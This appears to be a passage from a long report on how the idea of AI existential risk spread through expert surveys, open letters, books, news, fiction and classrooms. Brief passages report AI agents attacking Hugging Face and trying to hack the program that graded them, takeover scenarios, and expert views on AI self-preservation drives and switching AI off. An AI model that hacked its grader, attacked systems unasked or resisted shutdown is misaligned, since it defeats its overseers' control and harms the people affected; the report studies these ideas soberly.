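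Some known biases work in the opposite direction. People who had been undergraduates in Asia were less likely to respond, but those who did gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of attempts to predict human-level AI, warns that such surveys may contain too many researchers who are optimistic about what their field can achieve. That could make dangerous AI seem nearer without making it seem more dangerous. AI Impacts invited people from lists of published authors, whereas *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, also let people nominate themselves through a public form, which leaves more room for self-selection.

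Another doubt is what people mean by "5%". AI Impacts cites an experiment by Karger and colleagues (2023), who first showed people examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then asked for answers in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of extinction were almost a million times lower. Grace replies that someone who thinks the true figure is tiny would round it to 0% or 1%, and that nobody else seems to have found an effect of this size. She is probably right that the AI researchers surveyed did not mean one in a million. Still, the experiment is a reason not to treat 5% as more precise than "unlikely, but too likely to ignore".

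The charge that the survey's questions create the fear is harder to settle. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports criticism of the survey's framing and of its links to effective altruism. Grace notes that half the respondents answered questions about everyday harms, such as misinformation and inequality, before any about extinction. She concedes that it is unclear how much of the 5% refers to literal extinction, and suspects the share is low because some respondents wrote in other disasters.

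### The 2024 survey and what researchers worry about most

Grace's team collected its fourth set of answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026 as AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The organisation's own page calls this the largest such survey at the time, but that cannot be right because its 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a detailed account on a Hungarian news site, the team wrote to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 replies, and kept 1,580 after removing replies from people it had invited by mistake.

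The median answer to the general question doubled from 5% to 10%, but the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a median can stay at 5% for years and then jump to 10% once just over half of them choose 10% or more. In 2024, 51% did so across the three extinction questions combined. DailyAI reported that in 2023 the share ranged from 37.8% to 51.4%, depending on the question. Opinion probably became somewhat gloomier, but not twice as gloomy. The response rate also fell from 15% to 10%, so the two samples may differ in unmeasured ways.

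Researchers' forecasts of when machines will outperform people changed more clearly. In the first survey, they gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2061. That date moved to 2059 in the second survey, 2047 in the third and 2042 in the fourth. The answers were more than 18 months old when they appeared, and researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts finds respondents.

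Researchers took the danger seriously but disagreed about policy. When AI Impacts asked what speed of AI development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% chose faster, 34% slower and 29% the current speed. More of them worried about present or near dangers than about runaway machines. Portfolio reports that 83% thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly chosen goals.

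Extinction ranks lower still when nobody prompts for it. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) describes a University College London survey of 4,260 AI researchers in the summer of 2024. When respondents could name their main concern in their own words, only 3% named existential risk. AI Impacts puts that survey's response rate at 4%, so its sample may be unusual too. But the two results are compatible, because researchers can give extinction a 10% chance when asked for a number and still spend their working days thinking about something else. In the terms used earlier, they consider the risk fairly probable, but it has low salience for them.

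Smaller polls followed in the wake of Jacob Coxon's resignation from the AI company Anthropic in September 2026, when he warned that AI could kill everyone. In early October, the news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that more than four in ten gave at least a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe this century, but the largest group (37.9%) thought malicious use by people was the main danger of the next ten years. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* adds that 48.5% expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run. Even a perfectly random sample of 103 people would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way, so the poll cannot show whether the September news changed anyone's mind.

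The newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2050. Three mathematics professors in Gothenburg put the risk at 60–80%, while others found the evidence for a catastrophe very weak. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that a third group thought too little is known to give any estimate, an answer that surveys requiring a number cannot record well.

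### How the 5% figure travelled

In the 2023 survey, about half of the researchers who answered gave at least a 5% chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Journalists reported several simplified versions of this result.

Some news coverage did not distinguish the median from the mean. IFLScience called 5% the "mean prediction", although the mean was more than three times as high. IT Brew (2024) reported an "average estimate of 5%" for human extinction, which also left out disempowerment.

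Other articles omitted the words "at least", which hid how much the researchers disagreed. Their answers ranged from 0% to 100%. The headline of Jimmys Post's *There's a 5% chance of AI causing humans to go extinct* attributes the figure to scientists in general. The article is more careful, but it still reports that almost 58% of researchers saw "a 5 per cent chance" of extinction or another extremely bad outcome, when many of them had answered 20% or 50%. BroBible's *Largest Survey Of AI Researchers* reports that over 1,500 researchers put the chance of extinction at 5%. That number is probably 58% of the sample, which would make it a count of everyone who answered 5% or more.

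The Washington Examiner's *AI 'superintelligence' would pose 5% or greater risk of extinction, researchers claim* (2024) kept "or greater" but made the risk depend on AI becoming more intelligent than people. This had some basis, since respondents were told to assume human-level AI in one of the four questions, though not in the general one. TIME (2024) came closest to the original, reporting that a majority gave at least a 5% chance to extinction "or similarly severe outcomes".

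AI Impacts also misstated its own results when it posted on social media that a third to a half of respondents gave "over 10%". Those shares include everyone who answered exactly 10%. Field repeats this error and also cites 2061 as the median date for human-level AI, which is the 2016 result. Kestin and Soares (2026) are more careful in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. They report the median, the mean and the number of answers, and describe how they adapted the question for a public audience.

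In January 2024, Grace told reporters that the general belief in a "non-minuscule risk" mattered more than the exact percentage. But the percentage was easier to repeat, and by September 2026 the number in the headlines was 10%, an estimate from one person. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) took it from a post by Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10%. The summary above the article attributes the estimate to "AI safety researchers at Anthropic" and changes the period to "this decade", which ends several years sooner.

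Researchers have since put the survey question to language models. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports a median answer of 10% across 241 models from 33 developers. The paper warns that these answers are not independent judgements, since the models probably echo their training data, which include published polls of experts. A reader who asks a chatbot for its opinion may therefore get the AI Impacts figure back as though it were a second opinion.

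### Why researchers disagree

Interviews with researchers give their reasons for finding the argument strong or weak. In March 2022 Vael Gates put the standard arguments for existential risk to around 100 AI experts and asked what they thought. Gates found that machine-learning researchers prefer technical writing by people in their own field to philosophy. Field later transcribed 42 of the interviews, used the language model Claude to pick out the main objections, and turned the nine most common points into statements for his survey of 111 experts. The survey gives an idea of how common each view is.

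In Field's survey, 42% agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is "too far away to be worth worrying about". He defined AGI as AI better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Another 37% agreed that future AI systems will be tools without goals of their own, and 35% that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. Only 27% thought that existing methods could produce AGI. Only 17% agreed that safety research often slows progress and wastes time. In a written comment, one expert said the pressing danger was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways".

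That comment also helps interpret the 77% (78% in the abstract) who agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. The statement does not mention extinction or superintelligence, so someone worried about cyberattacks could agree with it and still reject Bostrom's argument.

Field groups the answers into two outlooks. People who see AI as a controllable tool tend to think that it will have no goals of its own, that it can be switched off and that the risks are overstated, and they want AGI sooner. People who see it as an uncontrollable agent expect advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and want researchers to take catastrophe seriously. He found these patterns by linking any two statements whose correlation was at least 0.25 (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). With a threshold this low, the links show that certain beliefs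 tend to go together, but not that experts fall into two camps, and many probably hold a mixture of both views.

Answers differed greatly by job. On the claim that catastrophic risks are overstated, safety researchers averaged 1.57 on a five-point scale, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. But very few respondents were safety researchers, only eight if the total was 86, which fits Field's percentages for each job better than 111 does.

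His most striking claim links unfamiliarity with AI safety to lack of concern. The 21% who, according to his abstract, "had heard of" instrumental convergence are the people who said they knew it well or fairly well. At least 37% had heard of the term, and probably more, because the other 63% include people who recognised only the name.

In the same survey, 51% of respondents agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AI, which is close to what instrumental convergence predicts. Some of them must have reached that view without being very familiar with the term.

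Among experts with a good knowledge of "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than people), 15% thought an AI could always be turned off, compared with 41% of the rest. Most of the links between familiarity with safety concepts and views on risk were weaker. The correlation between familiarity with instrumental convergence and the belief that risks are overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounted for only about 5% of the variation in that belief.

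Field suspects that experts are less concerned when they don't know the safety research. Those who have met only a caricature of the argument, with killer robots from *The Terminator*, might take it more seriously if they knew the technical work. Familiarity and concern could also be linked because worried people seek out the literature. Field also found that the most concerned experts were slightly less familiar with standard machine-learning concepts, so by the same reasoning, unfamiliarity with engineering might explain their concern.

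The AI Impacts data are some evidence against ignorance being the main reason. In that much larger sample, people who had thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines gave probabilities similar to, or only somewhat higher than, those from people who had thought little about them. Familiarity may matter, but a strong effect should have been easier to see among thousands of researchers.

Field's randomised reading test is the only part of his survey that could separate the two explanations. If ignorance keeps concern low, reading the case for concern should raise it. After participants read the passages, agreement that the risks are overstated fell slightly and agreement that researchers should be concerned rose slightly, but neither change was statistically significant. Those who read Aschenbrenner's dramatic scenario gave similar answers to those who read the magazine article that never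 mentioned existential risk. Field takes this as a sign that experts have settled worldviews and may be defensive about them.

The test was too small to support that conclusion. Only 87 people reached the final part of the survey after the reading, or about 22 for each passage. If Field had compared only the answers given after reading, two groups of that size would have had to differ by roughly 0.7 points on the five-point scale to stand out from chance. Comparing each person's answers before and after reading lowers that threshold somewhat, but the test could still have missed a modest effect. Some of the 24 people who dropped out may also have left in reaction to what they read, which would make the groups no longer comparable.

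The passages also took less than five minutes to read, which is too little time to make up for not knowing a whole field. Readers rated Russell's summary the most convincing of the four. He is a leading AI researcher writing about his own subject, the kind of author that Gates's interviewees said they preferred.

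## How open letters, later books, news and fiction passed the idea on

From 2023, many public warnings about advanced AI came from people who built it, the kind of messenger that Gates's interviewees preferred to philosophers. Most were short texts with long lists of signatures. A text that hundreds of people will sign has little room for a four-step argument, so each one included only parts of Bostrom's case.

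| Date | Warning | What it called for | How it described the danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | *Pause Giant AI Experiments* | A pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Propaganda, lost jobs, minds that might "replace us", loss of control of civilisation |
| May 2023 | 2023 extinction statement | Making the risk a global priority | Extinction |
| October 2025 | *Statement on Superintelligence* | A ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it | A range from economic obsolescence to "potential human extinction" |
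| July 2026 | *Pacing the Frontier* | American support for tools to control the pace of AI development | Progress too fast for people to understand or control the systems |
| September 2026 | Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* | Slower improvement of AI models, with outside evaluators inside each company | Loss of control, cyberattacks, bioterrorism, economic disruption |

### The two warnings of 2023

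The Future of Life Institute, which had distributed Musk's $10 million, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* in 2023, about four months after ChatGPT's release. The letter's notes cite Bostrom's book and a well-known critique of language models by researchers who study immediate harms. The letter repeats Bostrom's idea that machines may surpass people and escape their control, but gives none of his reasons for expecting such machines to be dangerous. The main text does not use the word "extinction". Its four rhetorical questions begin with propaganda and jobs and end with control of civilisation, so someone worried about any one of these could sign.

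More than 1,100 people had signed the letter when Fortune (2023) reported on it, leading with Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The total eventually passed 31,000. By 31 March the institute had explained in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that it did not want to stop all AI research, which was already clear from the letter. No major AI company paused. O'Brien (2025) later recalled in *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak* that Musk was quietly founding his own AI company at the time.

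The extinction statement of May 2023 kept only Bostrom's conclusion. Its single sentence does not mention superintelligence, explain how AI could cause extinction or propose a policy, which probably made it easier for people who disagreed about all three to sign. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Philosophers, climate scientists and pandemic experts also signed, but leaders from Meta did not.

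The comparison with other dangers grew stronger as it was repeated. The statement placed AI "alongside" pandemics and nuclear war as a priority. The Center's headline put the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War". Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, told *New York Times* readers that the signatories considered it "on a par with pandemics and nuclear wars". These claims differ, because a person can think that a 1% chance of extinction deserves a global effort and still think a pandemic far more likely.

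The Los Angeles Times (2023) asked in a headline whether the warning was a marketing ploy. The suspicion has some basis, because a company that calls its product dangerous also implies that it is powerful. But marketing doesn't explain the professors on the list, many of whom had no AI product to sell. Executives who ask governments to treat the risk from their products like the risk of nuclear war are also inviting regulation.

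The press release cites a poll in which 61% of Americans thought AI threatened humanity's future. Whatever threat they had in mind, they were worried before the statement came out.

### Royals, broadcasters and generals

The Future of Life Institute published a new statement of 30 words in October 2025. The preamble defines superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", which is close to Bostrom's definition. Its list of concerns includes losses of freedom and dignity and ends with extinction. As in 2023, the text does not explain why such a system would be hard to control.

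Its mix of signatories was new. O'Brien names Prince Harry and his wife Meghan, the conservative commentators Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, a former president of Ireland and the musician will.i.am. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, said the dispute had previously been "the nerds versus the nerds" and had now gone "very mainstream". He had written to the heads of the big American AI developers but did not expect them to sign. He said he wanted to "stigmatize the race to superintelligence" until the US government stepped in.

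Signatories had different reasons for signing. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt cited immediate harms, complaining about AI that grooms children and turns people into "slop junkies" for the sake of advertising. Stuart Russell wrote that the proposal was not "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", though the text uses the word "prohibition". News editors simplified the proposal in ways that made it sound more drastic. *Fortune* ran O'Brien's report under a headline about banning superintelligence "before it destroys the world", a prediction that is not in the statement.

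AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) counted more than 700 signatories to the statement on the first day. The total later passed 50,000, according to the Center for AI Safety, and then 134,000. These totals don't measure what share of the public agrees with the statement, because people who disagree can't sign against it. They also don't show how many signatories already held the view before they heard of the statement.

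### Warnings from inside the companies

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies made a request of their own in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It concerns AI that does AI research, and the "real risk" that progress "rapidly accelerates beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". This acceleration is the first step of Bostrom's argument, which he expressed in 2014 as an equation about machines that did not exist. The signatories believed that their employers might be close to building such machines.

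The letter doesn't mention extinction or say what an uncontrolled system might do. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) says he thinks the omission was deliberate and wise. He would have been more explicit about existential risk, but believes a blunter letter would have attracted fewer signatures. He also praises the choice of "pacing" over "pause", and the decision to ask only for tools that would make a slowdown possible. Fortune (2026) called the same language "notably careful and slightly vague".

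The first version had 1,171 signatures, and within two days Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported more than 1,200. The Decoder found Amodei, four other Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist on the list, but noted that the signatories disagreed with one another. Their published comments show this. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate without waiting for the government. Laura Weidinger, whose work on the social risks of language models was cited in the 2023 pause letter, wrote about governance and the public interest.

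CNA's *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks* included replies from two of the employers. OpenAI agreed that the world might need to slow AI development "at some point in the future", and Anthropic pointed to its own research on AI systems that improve themselves.

In January 2026, Amodei published a 38-page warning about superhuman AI. Axios, which had an advance copy, paraphrased it in *Behind the Curtain* (2026) as a warning of "civilization-level damage." In September he went further and called for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because in July a large group of AI agents that OpenAI was testing had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He writes that the agents tried to hack the program that graded them and sacrificed themselves for the success of the group.

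Amodei's case draws on a real event, the attack on Hugging Face, so it is less open than Bostrom's paperclip thought experiment to the complaint that it has no data. But it still depends on a forecast. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet, and that the possible damage would grow from there. An attack on one company is evidence that AI agents can do things nobody asked for, but it is much weaker evidence about what more capable agents would manage to do, or how soon.

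Amodei also rejects the pause that campaigners proposed in 2023. He writes that it "made little sense back then" because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the danger. In November, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that stopping or pausing AI was "both infeasible and undesirable", but he proposed laws that would include speed limits on AI that improves itself. People who hear that "the head of Anthropic wants to slow AI down" may not realise that his proposals fall far short of a ban on superintelligence.

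His rivals quickly agreed. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Altman's support and mentions that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. The commentator Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, writes that some people saw the plan as a marketing ploy before the share sale, while others thought it was nowhere near strong enough. He adds that President Trump rejected the slowdown and that Xi Jinping called it a "Cold War playbook". A company can be sincerely alarmed and still have a commercial interest in a slowdown. Amodei argues that coordination would let companies do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which gives a leading company a reason to prefer a joint slowdown to slowing down alone.

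The best-known advocate of the argument was a philosopher in 2014 and a chief executive by 2026. Besides giving reasons, the chief executive could claim first-hand knowledge of the systems. Listeners who can't judge the reasoning may reasonably give weight to that, much as Karnofsky did when he looked at which experts believed MIRI, but they also have to allow for what the speaker stands to gain. Chief executives did not entirely replace other advocates. Philosophers signed the 2023 statement, and celebrities led the coverage in 2025.

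Some of the same people and organisations were behind several of the warnings. Hinton and Bengio signed in both May 2023 and October 2025, Amodei signed in May 2023 and July 2026 before writing his essay, and one institute organised two of the letters. A newspaper reader who counts five warnings may therefore be counting several of the same people more than once.

### Books and scenarios after Bostrom

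Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. The book was written for general readers and became a *New York Times* bestseller. It keeps much more of the original argument than any of the letters, including the orthogonality and instrumental convergence theses, but drops the caution of Bostrom, who never committed to a probability. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods, everyone on Earth will die. A reader who finds this too confident might reject the whole case, including the parts that don't need such confidence.

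Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors released *AI 2027* online in April 2025. It is a story with specific dates, in which an invented American company uses AI to speed up its own research while racing a Chinese rival. In one of its two endings the machines kill nearly everyone, and in the other people slow down and keep control. The scenario makes Bostrom's first step much easier to picture, but its months and company names are invented, and readers may remember them as predictions. JD Vance, the American vice-president, said in an interview in May 2025 that he had read it. A YouTube film of the scenario by the careers charity 80,000 Hours has drawn millions of views, though that figure has the same weaknesses as the view count of Bostrom's TED talk.

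Vividness may matter less than its admirers hope, since Aschenbrenner's similar scenario made no clear difference to the experts in Field's small reading test.

### What the news covered

In content analysis, researchers write rules for sorting a set of newspaper articles into themes, then count the share in each. Roe and Perkins (2023), in *What they're not telling you about ChatGPT*, sorted 671 British headlines about AI from January to May 2023 and found that warnings of impending danger were prominent. The period covers the pause letter but almost none of the response to the extinction statement, which came out on 30 May.

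The invented headlines "AI could wipe out humanity", "AI could wipe out a million jobs" and "Fraudsters use AI to copy your daughter's voice" all warn of danger, but only the first is about existential risk. The share of headlines that are alarming is therefore an upper limit on the share about extinction, which could be far lower. Headlines can also be more dramatic than the articles beneath them, as happened with the 5% figure.

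The evidence that coverage has become more negative has a similar weakness. Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025) write in *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* that coverage of AI "and its applications, such as ChatGPT" has been increasingly negative, and cite a content analysis by Nguyen and Hekman. That analysis is dated 2024 because it appeared in a journal issue that year, but the journal published it online in 2022, before ChatGPT came out. It may be right about the earlier trend, but it cannot show how journalists covered ChatGPT or any of the five warnings.

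### Killer robots and quieter stories

*2001: A Space Odyssey* came out in 1968 and *The Terminator* in 1984, so many people had pictured AI turning on humanity long before Bostrom's book was published.

For *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022), Chubb, Reed and Cowling interviewed 25 scholars from computing, the social sciences, literature and other fields online in the summer of 2020. They asked which stories about AI were most common and which were missing. When discussing science fiction, the scholars mentioned *The Terminator* most often, followed by HAL, the computer in *2001*. They saw the common stories as extremes, either hopeful ones in which AI solves every problem or works like magic, or frightening ones in which it surpasses humanity and takes over or threatens people's jobs and safety.

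*The Terminator* is a poor guide to Bostrom's argument because its machines have humanoid bodies and set out to exterminate people. The superintelligence he describes needs neither a body nor hostility to be dangerous. HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, is much closer to his argument. One interviewee explained that HAL put the outcome of the mission above the lives of the crew, and called this an "error of specification". This illustrates the control problem, though many viewers probably remember HAL only as a murderous computer.

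In the interviews, one scholar said that Bostrom's book and Tegmark's had "wonderful stories" that made superintelligence easy to talk about, but that this didn't make it the greatest risk. Another asked how people would feel about AI if the first story they had seen about it was *WALL-E*, in which a small robot cleans up the mess humans left behind. Almost all of the scholars thought superintelligence belonged in fiction, though they said so two years before ChatGPT and some might answer differently now.

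Chubb and colleagues interviewed 25 academics and concluded that the dominant stories "distract and mislead" the public. The interviews cannot establish this, because the researchers did not speak to the public or examine the stories themselves. They acknowledge that they studied what scholars believe the dominant stories to be. The academics who said that ordinary people think of the Terminator may be right, but they were guessing.

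Bory and colleagues divide stories about AI into "strong" and "weak" narratives, a distinction Tucker (2025) explains in *WHO and artificial intelligence*. Strong narratives present AI as human-like, superintelligent or powerful enough to transform society, and include stories about existential risk. Weak narratives concern a particular use in a particular setting, such as a chatbot or automatic translation. "Weak" refers to the narrowness of the technology, so a weak narrative can still be about something important, such as a biased medical program.

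The distinction helps describe documents but is too broad for tracing the extinction claim, since a story in which AI ends all disease counts as strong, just like one in which it ends humanity. Tucker applied it to eight World Health Organization reports on future technology, published between 2021 and 2024. Strong narratives were rare and appeared only in the introductions, where they made the exercise seem urgent. The rest of the text dealt with matters such as poor data, bias and unequal access. So at least one large institution discussed the future of AI at length with hardly any mention of superintelligence. But six of the eight reports came out before 2023, and health officials have practical reasons to focus on hospitals.

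### Media habits and opinions of AI scientists

Walter and colleagues compared Americans' media habits with their opinions of AI scientists. They asked a national panel of adults about media use in March 2023 and about AI scientists in February 2024 and February 2025, with more than 1,500 people each time. Respondents rated 13 qualities, such as competence and trustworthiness, from 1 to 5. AI scientists scored lower overall than climate scientists or scientists in general. Their lowest score, about 2.3, was for avoiding unintended consequences.

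Media habits explained little of the variation in people's opinions of AI scientists. Political ideology alone accounted for 7% of it in 2024 and 2% in 2025. Adding the use of eight kinds of media raised those figures to about 17% and 7%. For opinions of scientists in general, ideology and media use together accounted for more than a third of the variation.

People who used more centrist news or more social media had slightly more favourable opinions of AI scientists in both 2024 and 2025, which doesn't fit well with blaming alarming news for negative opinions. Viewers of Fox News and users of alternative-health media had slightly less favourable opinions in 2024, but neither link was distinguishable from chance in 2025.

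Even a strong link would not show that the coverage caused the opinions. A person who distrusts experts in general may turn to alternative-health sites and also dislike AI scientists, without having read about AI there. Asking about media habits first helps a little, since an opinion formed in 2025 cannot have changed what someone watched in 2023, but many respondents may already have held their opinions by then. The survey recorded which outlets people used, not which stories about AI they saw. It also measured opinions of scientists rather than fear of extinction, and someone who gave them a low mark for unintended consequences may have been thinking of lost jobs. Walter and colleagues leave the question of cause to future studies.

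The weak link does not show that coverage had no effect, either. If every outlet had reported the extinction statement in the same way and made its readers equally more worried, opinions would have shifted across the country, but comparing people who used different outlets would not have revealed the shift.

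## What students think and how the idea entered universities

Walter and colleagues knew which news outlets people used, but not what they had read there about AI. A teacher knows what a class has read and heard, and can ask the same students for their views before and after. Geoff Anders of Leverage Research, a small American research group, did this in the spring of 2011, three years before Bostrom's book came out.

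### Two classes in 2011

In *AGI threat persuasion study*, Anders (2011) describes three sessions on AGI, here meaning AI with abilities about as broad as a person's, with each of two undergraduate classes. He wanted to move the students as far as he could towards believing that AGI would soon cause human extinction, and he openly used "rational and non-rational methods of persuasion".

The less rational methods included video. He looked for material that students would find "freaky", such as footage of the four-legged robot BigDog, and played two clips from *Terminator 2*. One shows a future war between people and robots. In the other, characters discuss how engineers came to build Skynet, the AI that started the war. He did not mention how unsettling the videos were, because he did not want the students to notice that he was trying to unsettle them.

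In the main exercise, students had to plan on behalf of a machine whose goal was to become the best possible chess player. Anders pointed out that a thunderstorm could cut the power, and the machine couldn't improve while switched off. A backup generator would fix that, but people might refuse to install one, a difficulty he called "the human compliance problem". The class had moved from chess to managing people without assuming that the machine was hostile. Bostrom published his own version of this reasoning, the instrumental convergence thesis, the following year.

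After the sessions, students predicted a larger and worse impact from AGI than they had before. The shift was statistically significant according to the paper's abstract, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce it, but the abstract does not give its size. Both measures also cover more than extinction, so a student who had come to expect mass unemployment could have changed their answers in the same way.

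Readers of the online forum LessWrong went through the paper in a thread called *Students asked to defend AGI danger update in favor of AGI riskiness*. One noticed that three students in the 8:30 class had no score from before the teaching, yet a table showed their whole score from afterwards as a change. Anders corrected the table, reintroduced the mistake in a later version, and corrected it again. His conclusions did not change, because he had based them on a different table that left out anyone who had missed a survey.

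The lack of a comparison group was harder to repair. One reader said that every threat they could think of would seem more believable to students who had to attend classes on it taught by a competent, convinced professor. Another suggested, among other options, teaching other classes that aliens were about to invade or that the biblical End Times were near. If those students' views had shifted just as far, the most likely explanation would be the teacher's authority rather than the argument about AI. Anders thought his first survey made a comparison class with no such teaching unnecessary, but he was interested in trying a different threat.

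He was probably right about the untaught class, since little else was likely to change students' minds about AGI over three sessions in 2011. But the first survey doesn't control for demand effects, and students have an unusually good reason to please a questioner who marks their work. Anders says he did his best to hide his own views, but his critics doubted that he had succeeded. He had called the AI arguments "awesome" or "epic" in earlier classes, brought in no expert who disagreed, and set no homework that would have given students time to find counterarguments.

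Some readers criticized the argument he taught, which was that almost any goal, pursued by a powerful enough AGI, would end in catastrophe, so a catastrophe was coming if AGI was. One reader replied that almost any possible computer program crashes, yet people use programs that work because programmers don't choose code at random. Another answered that programmers get working programs by running them, watching them fail and fixing them, which doesn't help if the first failure is fatal.

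Anders replied in the thread that he had wanted to find out whether his way of persuading students worked, not how they would respond to balanced evidence. This fairly answers the complaint about one-sided material, since persuasion is usually one-sided, but it doesn't answer the complaint about comparison groups. A test of persuasion still has to separate the effect of the method from students' wish to agree with their teacher. The result also has no bearing on whether AGI is dangerous, because the same clips and questions might have worked for a false claim.

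### A class that was not persuaded

An instructor at an urban public university in the United States taught students about AI and its risks in 2026 and found them mostly unmoved. *How my students think about AI*, written under the pseudonym dvd, describes courses on global politics that covered AI at the end of term, when they might otherwise have covered Ukraine or tariffs. Before the discussion, the students had read about AI and its risks, heard lectures on them, and nearly finished a project with Claude Code, a tool that writes software on request. They had also all handed in written answers.

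The students were frightened of AI, though not of superintelligence. At least a plurality expected AI to have taken the jobs they were hoping for by the time they graduated, and many raised a hand when asked whether they would personally starve because of it. They supported a pause on deploying AI so that people would have time to change their career plans. They were content for companies to keep training better models during the pause, because they worried about incapable systems being put in charge of things like nuclear power plants.

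The summer students dismissed "rogue" AI mainly because a chatbot does nothing until someone types a prompt. They argued that it therefore wants nothing and cannot want to stay switched on. They found the paperclip story interesting, but thought that a machine clever enough to extract iron from human blood would know that nobody had asked for that. Davis had made a similar objection to Bostrom's book. None of the students had heard of the attack on Hugging Face. When dvd described it, they thought the model had done what it was told to do, which was to hack.

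The students also distrusted the people giving the warnings. They reasoned that nobody would build a machine they expected to kill everyone. Some suspected that companies talked about extinction to distract from job losses or to avoid legal responsibility, as if Ford had sold cars with faulty brakes and then blamed "rogue cars". Several thought it would help if the executives did believe their own warnings, because fear for their own lives might be the only thing that would make them stop.

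These are the impressions of one teacher, dvd, who calls them a "synthetic consensus" and admits to having probably influenced the students. Another university teacher replied with a more mixed experience, having assigned the *AI 2027* scenario together with *AI as Normal Technology*, which argues that AI will change society gradually, as earlier technologies did. The arguments for existential risk convinced some students, but many remained sceptical, and many seemed to find *AI 2027* too much like science fiction.

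Anders, unlike dvd, set out to persuade his students, so we can't conclude that the argument had lost its force since 2011. But dvd's students had used chatbots since they were at school, and their main objection came directly from that experience. Anders's students had no such machine to compare with the one he described, and he supplied the pictures himself.

### Forty per cent at Harvard

In 2024, Hirabayashi and colleagues put the question to a larger group of students in a survey of Harvard undergraduates for the Harvard Undergraduate Association. About 40% agreed with the 2023 extinction statement. Kestin and Soares report 273 respondents, while the survey's summary gives 326, perhaps because some students skipped questions. Either figure is about 4% to 5% of Harvard College's roughly 7,000 undergraduates.

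A random sample of 273 students would have a margin of error of about six percentage points. Who chose to answer is a larger source of uncertainty, because students with strong feelings about AI are more likely to complete a survey about it. Those feelings may be enthusiasm or alarm, so the 40% could be too high or too low.

Most of the other questions were about studies and careers. Almost 90% of the students used generative AI, and for about a quarter of them it had begun to replace office hours and required reading. Half worried that it would harm their job prospects, and half that it would increase economic inequality. More than half wanted Harvard to offer more classes on the future effects of AI.

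Extinction came only about ten points behind jobs and inequality, but the questions on jobs and inequality were about worry, while the one on extinction was about priorities.

Harvard's students seem more sceptical than the American public. Kestin and Soares note that 70% of voters agreed with the same sentence in a July 2023 poll. The gap is large, but the two surveys were done in different years and recruited people differently, which may explain part of it. Kestin and Soares's own study of a 2026 talk at Harvard doesn't help much here, because only 4 of its 89 matched respondents were undergraduates.

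### What other student surveys mean by a threat

The largest recent survey of students that mentions a danger to humanity comes from Bangladesh. *Career anxiety in the age of artificial intelligence* (Islam, Piyas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 3,156 students at five universities. One question, about their perspective on the future of AI, had five possible answers, shortened slightly here.

| Answer | Share of students |
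|---|---|
| AI will completely take over human jobs and pose a serious threat to humanity | 15.43% |
| AI will significantly replace human jobs and create major challenges | 16.06% |
| AI will replace some jobs but also create new opportunities | 43.03% |
| AI will mostly assist humans, with limited job replacement | 11.88% |
| AI cannot take over human activities and will be a helpful tool | 13.59% |

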